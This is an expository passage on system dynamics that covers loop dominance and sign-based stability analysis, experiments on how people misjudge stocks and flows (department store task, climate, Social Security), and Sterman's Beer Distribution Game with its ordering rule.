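Richardson defines polarity by a derivative, which here is a(1 − 2x/M). It is positive when x is below M/2 and negative when x is above it. Dominance therefore shifts from word of mouth to the shrinking supply of new buyers when half the market has bought, which is when sales peak.

In a market of 1,000 people with a = 0.5 per year, sales run at 45 a year both when there are 100 buyers and when there are 900. One more buyer would raise that rate by 0.4 in the first case and lower it by 0.4 in the second. A manager who knew only the map and the current sales figure could not tell which case applied.

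The derivative is easy to interpret when there is only one stock. For larger systems, *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) presents a method that scores every loop at each step of a simulation. It starts by scoring the links. Suppose a ward's workload is twice the number of seriously ill patients plus the number of other patients. If the seriously ill rise from 5 to 7 and the others from 4 to 5, the workload rises from 14 to 19. The seriously ill account for 4 of the 5 extra units, so their link scores 4/5, and the link from the other patients scores 1/5. Negative links get a minus sign in front of their score.

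A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links. Dividing it by the sum of all the loop scores, ignoring their signs, gives the loop's share of the system's current behaviour. A loop with more than half is dominant. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein tested this method on a market of a million people in which one person owned the product at the start. The word-of-mouth loop's share fell from 51.2% to 48.8% within a sixteenth of a year, just as sales peaked, in agreement with the derivative.

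In the original method, the scores depended on how the modeller drew the flows, a flaw that Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein corrected in *Improving Loops that Matter*. In their example, a stock's inflow rises from 5 to 10 and its outflow from 4 to 5. The original formula divided the outflow by the net flow, 5 by 5, which gave a score of 1. If the modeller combined the two into a single net flow, the outflow's score dropped to 1/4, although the model was mathematically the same. The corrected formula divides the change in the outflow by the change in the net flow and gives 1/4 for both drawings. They used it to analyse a population that grows towards the limit of its food and space. The loop through births dominates until month 29, when growth is fastest. For the next two and a half months, two loops through deaths dominate together, and then the one that represents crowding takes over.

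Modellers can calculate correctly and still disagree about what dominance means. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein applied Loops that Matter to a model of a company that hires and fires workers to keep its inventory on target. They found that the large loop through inventory dominates throughout the cycle. Under older methods, dominance alternates between that loop and a small one in which the company adjusts its workforce. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback* (2020) explains that the older methods measure a loop's effect on one stock at a time, whereas Loops that Matter gives each loop one score for the whole system, so both results could be right. In *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, Hayward and Roach suspect that few modellers use such measures partly because they are hard to interpret.

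The method also gives no information about loops when a system isn't changing. In the nurse example, when r and k are both 0.10, nothing changes and every loop scores zero. But the two loops still have opposite effects of 10 nurses a year that cancel out, and if either were removed, the shortfall would start changing immediately.

A modeller also cannot always save effort by choosing the important loops from the diagram in advance. Forrester's Urban Dynamics model of a city has 43,722,744 loops (Eberlein and Schoenberg, 2020, *Finding the Loops that Matter*), so listing them all is impractical. Analysts used to pick a smaller set from the structure alone, usually the shortest loops that together covered the whole diagram. In his doctoral thesis, *Loops that Matter* (2020), Schoenberg objects that the structure does not contain enough information for this. He cites a small model with exponential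 growth in which the usual rule kept the balancing loops but missed the only reinforcing loop that could have produced the growth.

His alternative is to run the simulation first, search for loops along the strongest links at each step, and draw a simplified map from the results. When he tried this on Forrester's 1968 model of market growth, the map used about half of the variables and, by the method's own measure, accounted for 96.3% of the model's behaviour. The software colours an arrow grey if it stands for two routes with opposite signs. Such a map shows which loops matter, but drawing it requires a model that already has numbers.

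### Stability from signs alone

Ecologists often know which species eats which but not how strongly each affects the others. Richard Levins developed loop analysis for this situation in the 1970s. Justus (2006), in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling*, describes how the method treats a diagram of signed arrows as a matrix, a table in which each entry is the effect of one variable on the rate of change of another. It is used to determine whether a system will return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Feedback is grouped into levels by the number of variables involved. The system will return to equilibrium if feedback is negative at every level and strong enough at the lower levels compared with the higher ones.

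If an ecologist knows only the signs, this test usually gives no answer. In Justus's example with three variables, stability depends on whether the product of two link strengths is larger than the product of two others. But there are exceptions. In 1965 the economists James Quirk and Richard Ruppert found a set of conditions that guarantee stability whatever the strengths. In the version that Justus gives, a system is stable if:

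- every variable limits its own growth;
- no two variables directly reinforce each other;
- no loop has three or more variables.

Rabbits and foxes can meet these conditions. More rabbits mean more foxes, more foxes mean fewer rabbits, and each species also limits its own numbers by competing for food or territory. Near equilibrium, the two populations will return to it whether the foxes eat many rabbits or few. Quirk and Ruppert also proposed a looser version, in which only some of the variables need to limit themselves. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) reports that Jeffries and colleagues showed this version was wrong as stated, and that Yamada later proved it holds for all but a vanishingly small set of values.

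Few policy maps would pass the test. The conditions rule out every reinforcing loop between variables, so the burnout loop alone disqualifies the hospital map. They also rule out balancing loops of three or more variables, which is less intuitive. Gibson (2015), in *Sign Stability via Root Locus Analysis*, explains why by tracking the effect of increasing a loop's gain, the combined strength of its links. In a balancing loop of two variables, greater gain produces faster swings that still die away, but in a longer one, enough gain always makes the swings grow.

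*A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) gives the exact limit for a single balancing loop of n variables that all fade at the same rate when left alone. To find the gain, divide the strength of each link by the rate of fading and multiply the results together. The loop is stable only if

gain < (1 / cos(π/n))ⁿ

The limit is 8 for a loop of three variables and 4 for a loop of four, and it falls towards 1 as the loop gets longer. Each extra variable adds a small lag, so a long chain acts like a delay.

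Only stocks count as variables when a modeller applies these results to a causal-loop diagram. Workload and nurse shortage appear on the hospital's map, but both follow immediately from the number of nurses, so they do not add to the loop's mathematical length. Students do add to it, although the map hides them inside a delay. If a modeller treats them as one stock from which a steady fraction graduates each year, the training loop has two stocks, students and nurses, and on its own it will settle however strongly the planners respond. If the students move through a first, second and third year, the loop has four stocks, and a strong enough response will make it unstable. The usual map is identical in both cases, so even the rare guarantees that need no numbers may need a stock-and-flow diagram.

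Justus warns that the whole method applies only near an equilibrium and, strictly speaking, only to infinitely small disturbances, whereas a drought or a chemical spill is large. A hospital whose agency bill has grown for five years is probably not near an equilibrium. Justus still defends reasoning from signs because a vague description can be true, while the precise equations in a numerical model often rest on simplifications that everyone knows are false.

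### What signs can rule out

Signs are more useful for ruling out kinds of behavior. Around 1980 the biologist René Thomas proposed two rules, which *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) sets out. A system can have more than one steady state only if it contains a reinforcing loop, and it can have stable oscillations only if it contains a balancing loop. Christophe Soulé later proved the steady-state rule for systems of differential equations. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009) proves the oscillation rule for networks whose variables have a limited number of levels.

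Suppose a consultant tells the hospital that it is caught in a trap, and that one large recruitment drive would bring it to full staffing permanently. This can be true only if the system has two steady states, which requires at least one reinforcing loop. If the map were complete and had no reinforcing loops, the managers could reject the claim without collecting any data. The map has three, so the trap is possible, but reinforcing loops do not guarantee a second steady state.

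The rules exclude fewer behaviors as maps become more detailed. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) points out that any reversible chemical reaction counts as a reinforcing loop, so most reaction networks automatically meet Thomas's condition for several steady states. A policy map with dozens of arrows will usually contain both reinforcing and balancing loops, and the rules will then exclude neither traps nor cycles.

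### The direction of a lasting change

Policy makers often ask whether a permanent change in one variable will leave another higher or lower once the system settles, which is a more modest question than whether the system is stable. Loop analysis can answer it if every chain of influence from the first variable to the second, including the feedback among the remaining variables, pushes in the same direction, but usually some chains push the second variable up and others push it down.

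Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, tested whether counting the chains could substitute for knowing their strengths. They gave each prediction a weight equal to the difference between the number of chains pushing up and the number pushing down, divided by the total. Six chains against one gives 5/7, or 0.71, and a tie gives zero. They assigned random strengths to the links in 18 model ecosystems, with five or ten species or other variables, 5,000 times and checked how often the count predicted the right direction. The predictions were generally right more than 90% of the time when the weight was above 0.5, but accuracy fell rapidly below that.

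This is better than one might expect from signs alone, but the test was favourable in some respects. It compared the count with simulations of the same diagrams, so every arrow was correct, and it left out all the unstable cases. Some models of real ecosystems also fall below the threshold, although Dambacher and colleagues stress that not all do. In a published food web for Narragansett Bay, no prediction had a weight above 0.31 and the average was 0.10. In a web for an abandoned field, only 4 of 36 predictions had a weight above zero.

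The hospital's map has examples of both kinds. A permanent rise in the number of patients increases the workload, which reduces the number of nurses in post through burnout, agency spending and mentoring time. The managers can see from the signs that more patients will probably mean fewer nurses as well as more work for those who remain, although the training loop will later counteract the loss.

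Agency cover is different because its direct effect on workload and its effect through the recruitment budget have opposite signs. Managers cannot tell from the map alone whether the hospital ends up better or worse off. They also need to know how many recruits the money would have paid for, how soon those recruits would have started, and how long they would have stayed.

A map can therefore show which loops exist, by what routes a policy might backfire, and which effects are impossible because no path leads to them. These answers depend on the arrows being right, since a missing arrow can hide a real effect. The planners need magnitudes to work out whether the shortage will shrink, when it will change direction, how far it will overshoot, and which loop is currently dominant. Modellers disagree about whether uncertain magnitudes are worth estimating, but a little information can be enough.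 To learn whether the shortfall of 100 will grow or shrink at first, the planners need only find out whether training reduces it by more each year than resignations increase it.

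## Written tests of how people reason about accumulation

The nurse planners had to deal with feedback loops and delays. Researchers have also given people much simpler problems, with one stock, one inflow, one outflow and no feedback or delay, and many educated adults get those wrong too.

### The bathtub and the department store

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water running in and draining out, and asked them to sketch how the water level would change. The patterns were simple, but according to Cronin and colleagues, fewer than half of the students answered correctly. Sterman writes in a footnote to *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* that 83% of the MIT students solved the simplest bathtub problem, so the low score probably comes from harder problems.

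The department store task doesn't require drawing. Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students a line graph showing how many people entered and left a store in each of 30 minutes. The students had to say in which minute the most people entered, the most people left, the store was fullest, and the store was emptiest. They could also tick a box marked "Can't be determined". Most of the students were at MIT, all had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

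Nearly all the participants could read the graph: 96% identified when the most people entered the store, and 95% identified when the most left. But only 44% identified when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were, even though the researchers accepted answers that were off by a minute.

The solution requires no arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. It must have been emptiest at the beginning or the end, and comparing the areas between the lines shows which. The area after minute 13 is twice as large as the area before it, so the store lost more people than it had gained and was emptiest at the end. Twelve members of MIT's support staff, asked only which area was larger, all answered correctly.

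Cronin and colleagues also used a 12-minute version, which is short enough to check by hand. The last two columns here show the sums that people had to do or avoid.

| Minute | Enter | Leave | Net change | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
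| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store was fullest in minutes 6 and 7. Someone who confused "fullest" with "filling fastest" would choose minute 2, when the store had gained only half as many people as it eventually would. The same person would choose minute 9 as the emptiest, although the store still held one more person than at the start.

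This was the most common mistake in the 30-minute version. Of the students, 29% thought the store was fullest in minute 8, when the net inflow was greatest, and 30% thought it was emptiest in minute 17, when the net outflow was greatest. Another 17% ticked the box for the fullest minute, and another 25% ticked it for the emptiest.

Cronin and colleagues call the general problem stock-flow failure: misjudging how a stock changes even when its inflow and outflow are plainly shown. They call the typical mistake the correlation heuristic, a rule of thumb that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its flows. The rule works for exponential growth but fails for any other pattern. If the net flow grows as e^(gt), the amount it adds to the stock also grows in proportion to e^(gt), so the two curves have the same shape.

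### Testing other explanations

Cronin and colleagues changed the task one feature at a time to test whether the students understood accumulation but the task had overloaded, confused or bored them.

| Version of the task | Participants | Found fullest | Found emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 minutes | 173 graduate students | 44% | 31% |
| 12 minutes, line graph | 63 graduate students | 52% | 41% |
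| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 graduate students | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table | 78 graduate students | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written out in words | 59 graduate students | 47% | 42% |
| Store | 18 undergraduates | 22% | 17% |
| Bathtub | 13 undergraduates | 23% | 31% |
| Two cars | 16 undergraduates | 38% | 31% |
| No incentive | 37 undergraduates | 19% | 22% |
| Incentive, first attempt | 32 undergraduates | 16% | 13% |
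| Five minutes, no warm-up | 37 undergraduates | 8% | 16% |
| Five minutes, after a warm-up | 37 undergraduates | 27% | 38% |

Neither reducing the data from 60 numbers to 24 nor replacing graphs with a table or text made a significant difference to performance, though bars may have helped a little. The display did change the kind of mistake people made. Among those who failed to identify the fullest minute, 44% of the line-graph group chose the minute with the greatest net inflow, compared with 3% of the table group and 6% of the text group. Most of the table group's wrong answers were "Can't be determined". People fail about as often when they don't use the correlation heuristic, so it explains how they misread a line graph better than it explains why they fail.

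To test whether familiar settings improved scores, the researchers relabelled the original graph. One version showed water entering and leaving a bathtub, and another showed the speeds of two cars, with the distance between them as the stock. Scores didn't differ significantly, but with 13 to 18 students in each group, the researchers could have detected only a large improvement.

As an incentive, students could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. The experimenter marked their wrong answers and sent them back to try again. Of the 27 who got the fullest minute wrong the first time, only four got it right on the second attempt. More than 80% eventually solved each question, but they needed 4.6 attempts on average to solve both, and some may have found the answers by elimination. Many couldn't believe that their first answers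 were wrong.

Errors on the warm-up question are harder to explain away. The question described an empty store that 10 people enter and five leave every minute, and asked students how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Of the 37 undergraduates, 18 got this wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. None of the 18 found the fullest minute in the main task, compared with 53% of the others. Some of these students apparently lacked the idea of a running total, rather than having it and forgetting to use it.

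In the last experiment, 282 graduate students at MIT each saw one of eight pairs of inflow and outflow lines and graphed the number of people in the store. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, but the share ranged from 83% when the flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% matched the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

Some of these mistakes matter more than others. When the outflow was constant and the inflow rose above it in a straight line, the store filled faster and faster. More than half of the students got this wrong, but nearly all of those drew a straight rising line, so they missed only the curve. When the inflow rose but stayed below the outflow, the store was emptying, but about 18% of the students who saw this pattern drew it filling. When the inflow fell but stayed above the outflow, the store was still filling, but about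 15% drew it falling in a straight line. A newspaper would make this last mistake if it reported that a health service was losing nurses because recruitment was down, when recruitment still exceeded departures. The mistake is fairly common even among technically trained students at MIT, but much less common than the overall failure rate of 46% suggests.

### Whether the task misleads people

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, blame the questionnaire. They take understanding accumulation to mean knowing that a stock rises when more flows in than out and falls when less does, and they argue that none of the four questions tests this directly. People can answer the first two by finding peaks on the graph, which encourages them to keep looking for peaks. The "Can't be determined" box suggests that a question may be unanswerable. Finding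 the minute when the stock is lowest also requires comparing two areas, which is a separate skill.

In the first experiment, 69 students in Helsinki were randomly given either the original questionnaire or a revised one. The revised version had smoother curves and no box, and it replaced the two questions about flows with one about when the number of people in the store increased and when it decreased. With this version, 88% correctly identified the minute when the most people were in the store, against 41% with the original, and 72% identified the minute when the fewest were, against 24%. Another 63 students who answered the revised questions with the original jagged curves did just as well (90% and 76%), so the smoothing probably mattered little.

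Their other results are less clear. In the largest experiment, with 219 people, they split the new opening question into two, one about increase and one about decrease, and the advantage vanished. With the revised version, 58% found the fullest minute, compared with 57% with the original. In a fourth experiment, asking people to explain in writing how to use the graph raised the score from 44% to 70%, and dropping the question about the emptiest minute raised it to 69%. With both changes, the score was only 55%, not significantly better than with the original. Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that people do understand accumulation, but they don't explain the result of the third experiment.

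The first experiment shows that a person can fail the original task and still have the knowledge to solve it. But asking when the number increased and when it decreased gives away much of the solution, since it reveals that the store first fills and then empties. Someone reading about recruitment or the deficit gets no such hint. The original questionnaire produced nearly the same scores in Helsinki as at MIT, 50% and 34%, so the poor performance is at least easy to reproduce.

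Other researchers have looked for a cause in how people approach the problem. *Do People Possess a Global and Ordinal Understanding of Accumulation?* distinguishes between understanding how a stock depends on its flows and being able to apply that understanding to a numerical problem. Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023), in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, cite an experiment in which people who worked through a problem detail by detail relied more on faulty methods than people who considered it as a whole. Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015), in *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, suspected that people answer too intuitively. They tested 400 people and found that solving an analytical question just before the department store task "marginally" improved their chances of answering it correctly. Answering too intuitively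 may therefore explain some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

People also differ in which features of a graph they look at, and their accuracy differs accordingly. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) used a task with no outflow. They showed 640 people two graphs of a running total, such as the number of people vaccinated in two countries. Both totals had reached the same level after 20 weeks, but one might be speeding up while the other was levelling off. When asked which total would reach a target first, about 62% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among those who explained their choice, 95% of the people who cited the rate of increase were right, compared with 2% of those who relied on the early or middle part of the graph.

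### Whether teaching helps

Courses in system dynamics teach accumulation directly, but Sterman reviewed the earlier studies and found mixed evidence that they help. In one study, by Pala and Vennix (2005), students who took a course improved on the department store task, but did worse than before on a manufacturing problem and no better on a climate problem. The improvement could have come from seeing the same task twice.

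Sterman avoided that problem in his own course at MIT by using two different tests. On the first day in 2008, 255 students took the department store task. The minute when the store was fullest was correctly identified by 51%, and the minute when it was emptiest by 38%. In the ninth class, after two sessions on stocks and flows, the textbook chapters and an assignment, 167 of them took the drawing test. Of these, 25% drew the wrong shape, compared with 46% of the previous year's students, who had taken the same test on their first day. The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow was 13%, compared with 33% the year before. On the hardest patterns, 41% still failed.

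The students in the two years were similar in age and education, but they were not randomly assigned. Sterman also tested them in the classroom where they had just studied the subject. He leaves open whether they would recognise a stock outside the course and how long the skill would last.

Choudhary and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using random selection. Ninety students applied for a course on modelling social systems at an Indian institute of technology, and a computer picked 45 of them to take it. The others received no teaching. At the start, both groups did badly on the department store task, with 16% to 20% answering each of the harder questions correctly. The first group then had 42 hours of lectures, laboratory work and projects over five months. Afterwards, they got 64% of their answers right across the eight drawing problems, compared with 27% for the untaught group.

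Most of the gain came late in the course. On the four problems set halfway through, the taught students averaged about 48% and the others 31%. On the four set at the end, they averaged roughly 80% and 24%. Because the two sets contained different problems, the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the extra weeks helped, but it suggests that a short introduction would achieve less. When students got the three hardest problems wrong, the taught students were about as likely as the others to have copied the shape of a flow.

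Together, the two studies suggest that stock-flow failure is not a fixed limit of the mind. They do not show whether an afternoon's training would help a minister's office as much, because both groups of students took their final test on the kind of graph they had been learning about.

### Greenhouse gases, debt and jobs

The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock. Emissions add to it, while oceans, plants and other sinks remove some of it. Cronin and colleagues wrote that emissions were roughly twice the rate of removal at the time. If emissions were 10 units a year and removal stayed at 5, the atmosphere would still gain 3 units a year after emissions were cut by a fifth, to 8. The concentration would stop rising only when emissions fell to 5.

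Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) showed participants a graph in which the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises and then levels off by 2100, and asked them to draw the emissions that would produce it. The correct emissions line falls until it meets the removal line. Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, report that at least half of the participants drew emissions that copied the shape of the concentration. Cronin and colleagues attribute this error to the "vast majority" of adults. On either account, many people believed that the concentration could level off while emissions stayed well above removal.

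Kary and colleagues gave a computer version of this task to 202 psychology students in Australia. Researchers usually sort such drawings by eye and must judge how close a match counts as the correlation heuristic. Some have averaged everyone's answers instead, but if half of a class draws rising emissions and half draws falling ones, the average is a flat line that nobody drew. Kary and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates which of several patterns each person followed. They expected two main patterns, rising and falling emissions, plus a few others. The others turned out to be a flat line and a rise followed by an abrupt drop. Only the rising line looks like the correlation heuristic, so a teacher would have more than one mistake to correct.

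Fifty of the same students were given a problem about weekly spending, earnings and total debt instead of carbon dioxide. Another 51 had the climate problem with the financial terms added in brackets, so that removal by sinks was also labelled "earnings". Both groups drew fewer rising lines than the 101 students who had the climate problem alone. This seems to contradict the experiment with the bathtub and the cars, where a familiar setting made no difference, but the groups in that experiment were much smaller. The students came from six studies over two years, and five of the studies supplied only one version of the problem, so differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

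Household debt differs from public debt, and none of these experiments used a national budget. But Cronin and colleagues do point out why voters might be misled. From 1950 to 2005, the US deficit and the national debt both grew strongly, with a correlation of 0.80, so anyone who assumed that the two move together would mostly have been right. The assumption fails when the deficit begins to shrink, because the debt keeps growing.

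The choice of graph can also change people's opinions even when nobody makes an arithmetic mistake. *Inflow Neglect* (Weber, Spiller and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used US employment in 2009, when the number of people in work was falling more slowly each month. Most people who saw the monthly change thought the economy was getting better, while most who saw the number in work thought it was getting worse. Both views were reasonable, so a government and its opponents could each publish the graph that supported their case.

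### When a fund runs out

Social Security, the US public pension system, pays benefits mainly from payroll taxes and keeps its reserves in trust funds. According to Weber and colleagues, the trustees' 2025 report projected that the combined funds would run out by 2034 unless Congress acted. Ekins and Messinger (2026) wrote in June that the funds' finances had since deteriorated further. But payroll taxes would still cover roughly 75% to 80% of the benefits due after the reserves ran out.

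Many Americans expect to receive no benefits. Weber and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call inflow neglect, in which people forget that the inflow will continue when a stock is about to run out, and conclude that the outflow must stop. In their first experiment, 1,001 people read a short account of the funds with one of two graphs. Of those who saw the falling balance, 64% thought that benefits would end completely, compared with 56% of those who saw income and spending. But more of the people who saw the balance graph knew when the money would run out (80%, compared with 72% of the others).

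Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, 54% of people expected benefits to end whether or not the graph included a line for the benefits that the system could still afford. In the other, some people saw a graph of income minus spending, which slopes downwards much as the balance does. About 53% of them expected benefits to end, compared with 60% for the balance graph and 54% for separate lines. If people simply expected benefits to follow the slope of the graph they saw, the graph of income minus spending should have misled as many people as the balance graph did. Inflow neglect therefore seems to be a different error from the correlation heuristic.

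Asking people about payroll taxes first reduced the belief that Social Security benefits would end far more than any graph did. Weber and colleagues asked whether Social Security would go on collecting these taxes after its trust funds ran out, and what it would do with the money. About 90% knew that the taxes would continue. In a sample of 2,001 people, 62% of those asked about benefits first thought benefits would end, compared with 39% of those asked the tax questions first. An earlier experiment with 1,001 people had almost the same result, 66% against 43%.

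Most of these people already knew the fact they needed but had not used it, unlike the undergraduates who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The question gave them no new information, though asking what the system would do with the money is an obvious hint. About four in ten people still got the problem wrong after answering the question.

To test whether people make the same error outside Social Security, Weber and colleagues ran a similar experiment about a fictional company that was selling batteries faster than it made them. Once its warehouse is empty, the company can still ship whatever it produces. Of the 1,002 participants, 41% thought shipments would stop, or 23% if they had first considered what would happen to production. The error is not confined to Social Security, but it was less common here, so distrust of the government or alarming news coverage could explain some of the pessimism about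 pensions.

People can reach a correct answer with a wrong mental model. In one of the experiments, 23% of people wrongly believed that Social Security works like a personal savings account. They were less likely than the others to think that benefits would end (49% against 57%), perhaps because they thought their own money was safe.

News coverage of Social Security often focuses on the trust fund's balance. The Center for Retirement Research's *Headlines Sway Perception of Social Security* gives "Trust Fund to Run Dry in 2035" as an example. The centre showed more than 3,000 workers the same article under one of four headlines. According to InvestmentNews' *Media coverage of Social Security could affect claiming age*, workers whose headline emphasised when the reserves would run out planned to claim their pensions a year earlier, on average, than those who read about a "long-term financing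 shortfall". They did not plan to save more. Claiming early usually means a smaller monthly pension for life, so the misunderstanding could be expensive if people acted on those plans. The experiment did not track whether they did.

### From a test paper to a decision

Most of the answers in these experiments came from students and paid online volunteers, who typically spent about ten minutes and had little at stake. An official who has to forecast the number of nurses can take a week, use a spreadsheet and ask a colleague to check the work. Often the official has nothing to infer, because the health service publishes the number of nurses as well as the number of recruits. A finance ministry doesn't rely on intuition to work out next year's debt, but the voters and journalists who judge the ministry may well do so, and the tests match their situation more closely.

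In other ways the tests are easier than real decisions. They show the inflow and outflow side by side, correctly labelled and with no data missing. A hospital manager may know how many nurses joined last month but not how many are about to leave, and may not have thought of staffing in terms of stocks and flows.

Misunderstanding accumulation also doesn't necessarily determine which policy a person supports. Sterman has argued that people who misunderstand how carbon dioxide builds up are more willing to wait and see before cutting emissions. That is plausible, but someone who draws the correct curve could still oppose the cuts because of their cost, and someone who draws the wrong one could support them.

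Above all, people taking a written test cannot act, watch the result and try again. People who could not sketch the water level in a bathtub can still fill one without letting it overflow, because they can see the water and turn off the tap. Choudhary and colleagues point out that people get no such immediate feedback from the climate, and that by the time they notice the effects of their emissions, the gas is already in the atmosphere.

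## Experiments in which people manage a simulated system

In a management game, each player runs a simulated company, fishery or town and makes the same kind of decision each week or year of the game. Players see the results, worked out on a computer or a game board, and these shape their next decision. Researchers compare the player's costs or profits with a benchmark, often the result of following a simple rule in the same game.

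Most people manage these simulated systems badly. System dynamics researchers blame misperception of feedback, in which people act as if a system's feedback loops, delays and nonlinear effects were absent or weaker than they are. The written tests could not reveal this error because their stocks had no feedback. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a board game in which players run up costs ten times higher than necessary.

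### The beer game

Four players form a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders it from a wholesaler, who orders it from a distributor, who orders it from a factory. Pennies stand for cases of beer. Beer arrives at least three weeks after it is ordered, and later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs its owner 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each player bets $1, and the team with the lowest total cost wins all the money.

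Each player starts with 12 cases in stock. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they switch to eight for the rest of the game. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal version 1989) draws on 48 games played by students and business executives over four years. Sterman discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors and kept 11, with 44 players.

| Position | Average cost | Benchmark cost | Peak order, cases a week | Week of peak |
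|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | – | – | 8 | 5 |
| Retailer | $383 | $46 | 15 | 16 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 | 19 | 16 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 | 27 | 21 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 | 32 | 20 |

When their stocks ran low, players ordered more, and their suppliers ran low in turn. The worst backlogs averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, stocks peaked at an average of 40 cases a few weeks later, and orders collapsed. Customers had raised their orders by four cases a week, but the factories raised theirs by 28. Supply chain researchers use the term "bullwhip effect" for swings that grow from customer to factory.

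The best possible way to play is hard to calculate, so Sterman simulated an ordering rule with many settings and used the lowest-cost result as his benchmark. The rule used only the information players had each week, but he chose its settings knowing how customers would behave. The tenfold gap in costs therefore somewhat overstates the players' mistakes. The swings are harder to excuse, because customers changed their orders only once.

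### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players order what they expect to sell and then adjust for two gaps:

order = D + α(S* − S) + αβ(L* − L)

Here D is expected demand, S is the player's stock minus any backlog, and L is the beer already on order. S* and L* are the player's targets for S and L. The player tries to close a fraction α of the gap in stock each week, and β is the weight the player gives to beer on order compared with beer in stock. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing.

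β is the fraction of the cases on order that a player takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A player with a β of 0 ignores each order until it arrives. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because no food has come yet.

On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. α averaged 0.26 and β averaged 0.34, so players gave the beer on order about a third of the weight they should have. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of it.

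In a small example, two players each have 12 cases of beer in stock, want to keep 12, and wait three weeks for every order. Demand has just risen from four cases a week to eight, and both correctly expect it to stay there. Both try to close the whole gap each week (α = 1), but the first ignores the beer on order and the second counts all of it. The second player wants 16 cases on order to cover the next two weeks of sales, and the new order covers the third week.

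| Week | Stock, first player | Order, first player | Stock, second player | Order, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

In week 1 the second player is four cases short in stock and eight short on order, and so orders 12 cases on top of the usual eight. Stock keeps falling for two more weeks, but the second player orders no more extra cases because the missing beer is on its way. The first player responds to the same falling stock again every week, and over four weeks orders 32 cases more than customers buy, when 12 would have been enough. When the surplus arrives, the first player stops ordering, and by week 13 there is a new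 backlog.

Two of the real factory players differed in the same way. The one on the Grizzly team closed 65% of the gap each week and ignored the beer on order. When the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, this player's rose from four to 50. The factory later held as many as 69 cases while the distributor was ordering about five a week. The Suds team's factory player had a distributor whose orders varied more, reaching 50 cases, but counted all the beer on order and closed only 35% of the gap. This factory's orders varied less than its distributor's.

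Players also raised costs by changing their orders erratically from week to week. When Sterman simulated the game with each player replaced by a rule fitted to that player's orders, costs fell by about 5%.

### Blaming the customers

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a steep fall. Only a few drew a nearly constant level, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought they would have done better with more accurate demand forecasts. Managers at General Electric had similarly blamed the business cycle.

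These sketches are weaker evidence than they look. Only the retailer can see customer demand, so a factory player who receives huge orders and then almost none has good reason to suspect that demand changed. Players had no such reason in a version of the game that Dogan and Sterman analysed. Customers bought four cases a week throughout, and the experimenters told every player so before the game began. Orders still fluctuated, with larger fluctuations further along the chain from the customer.

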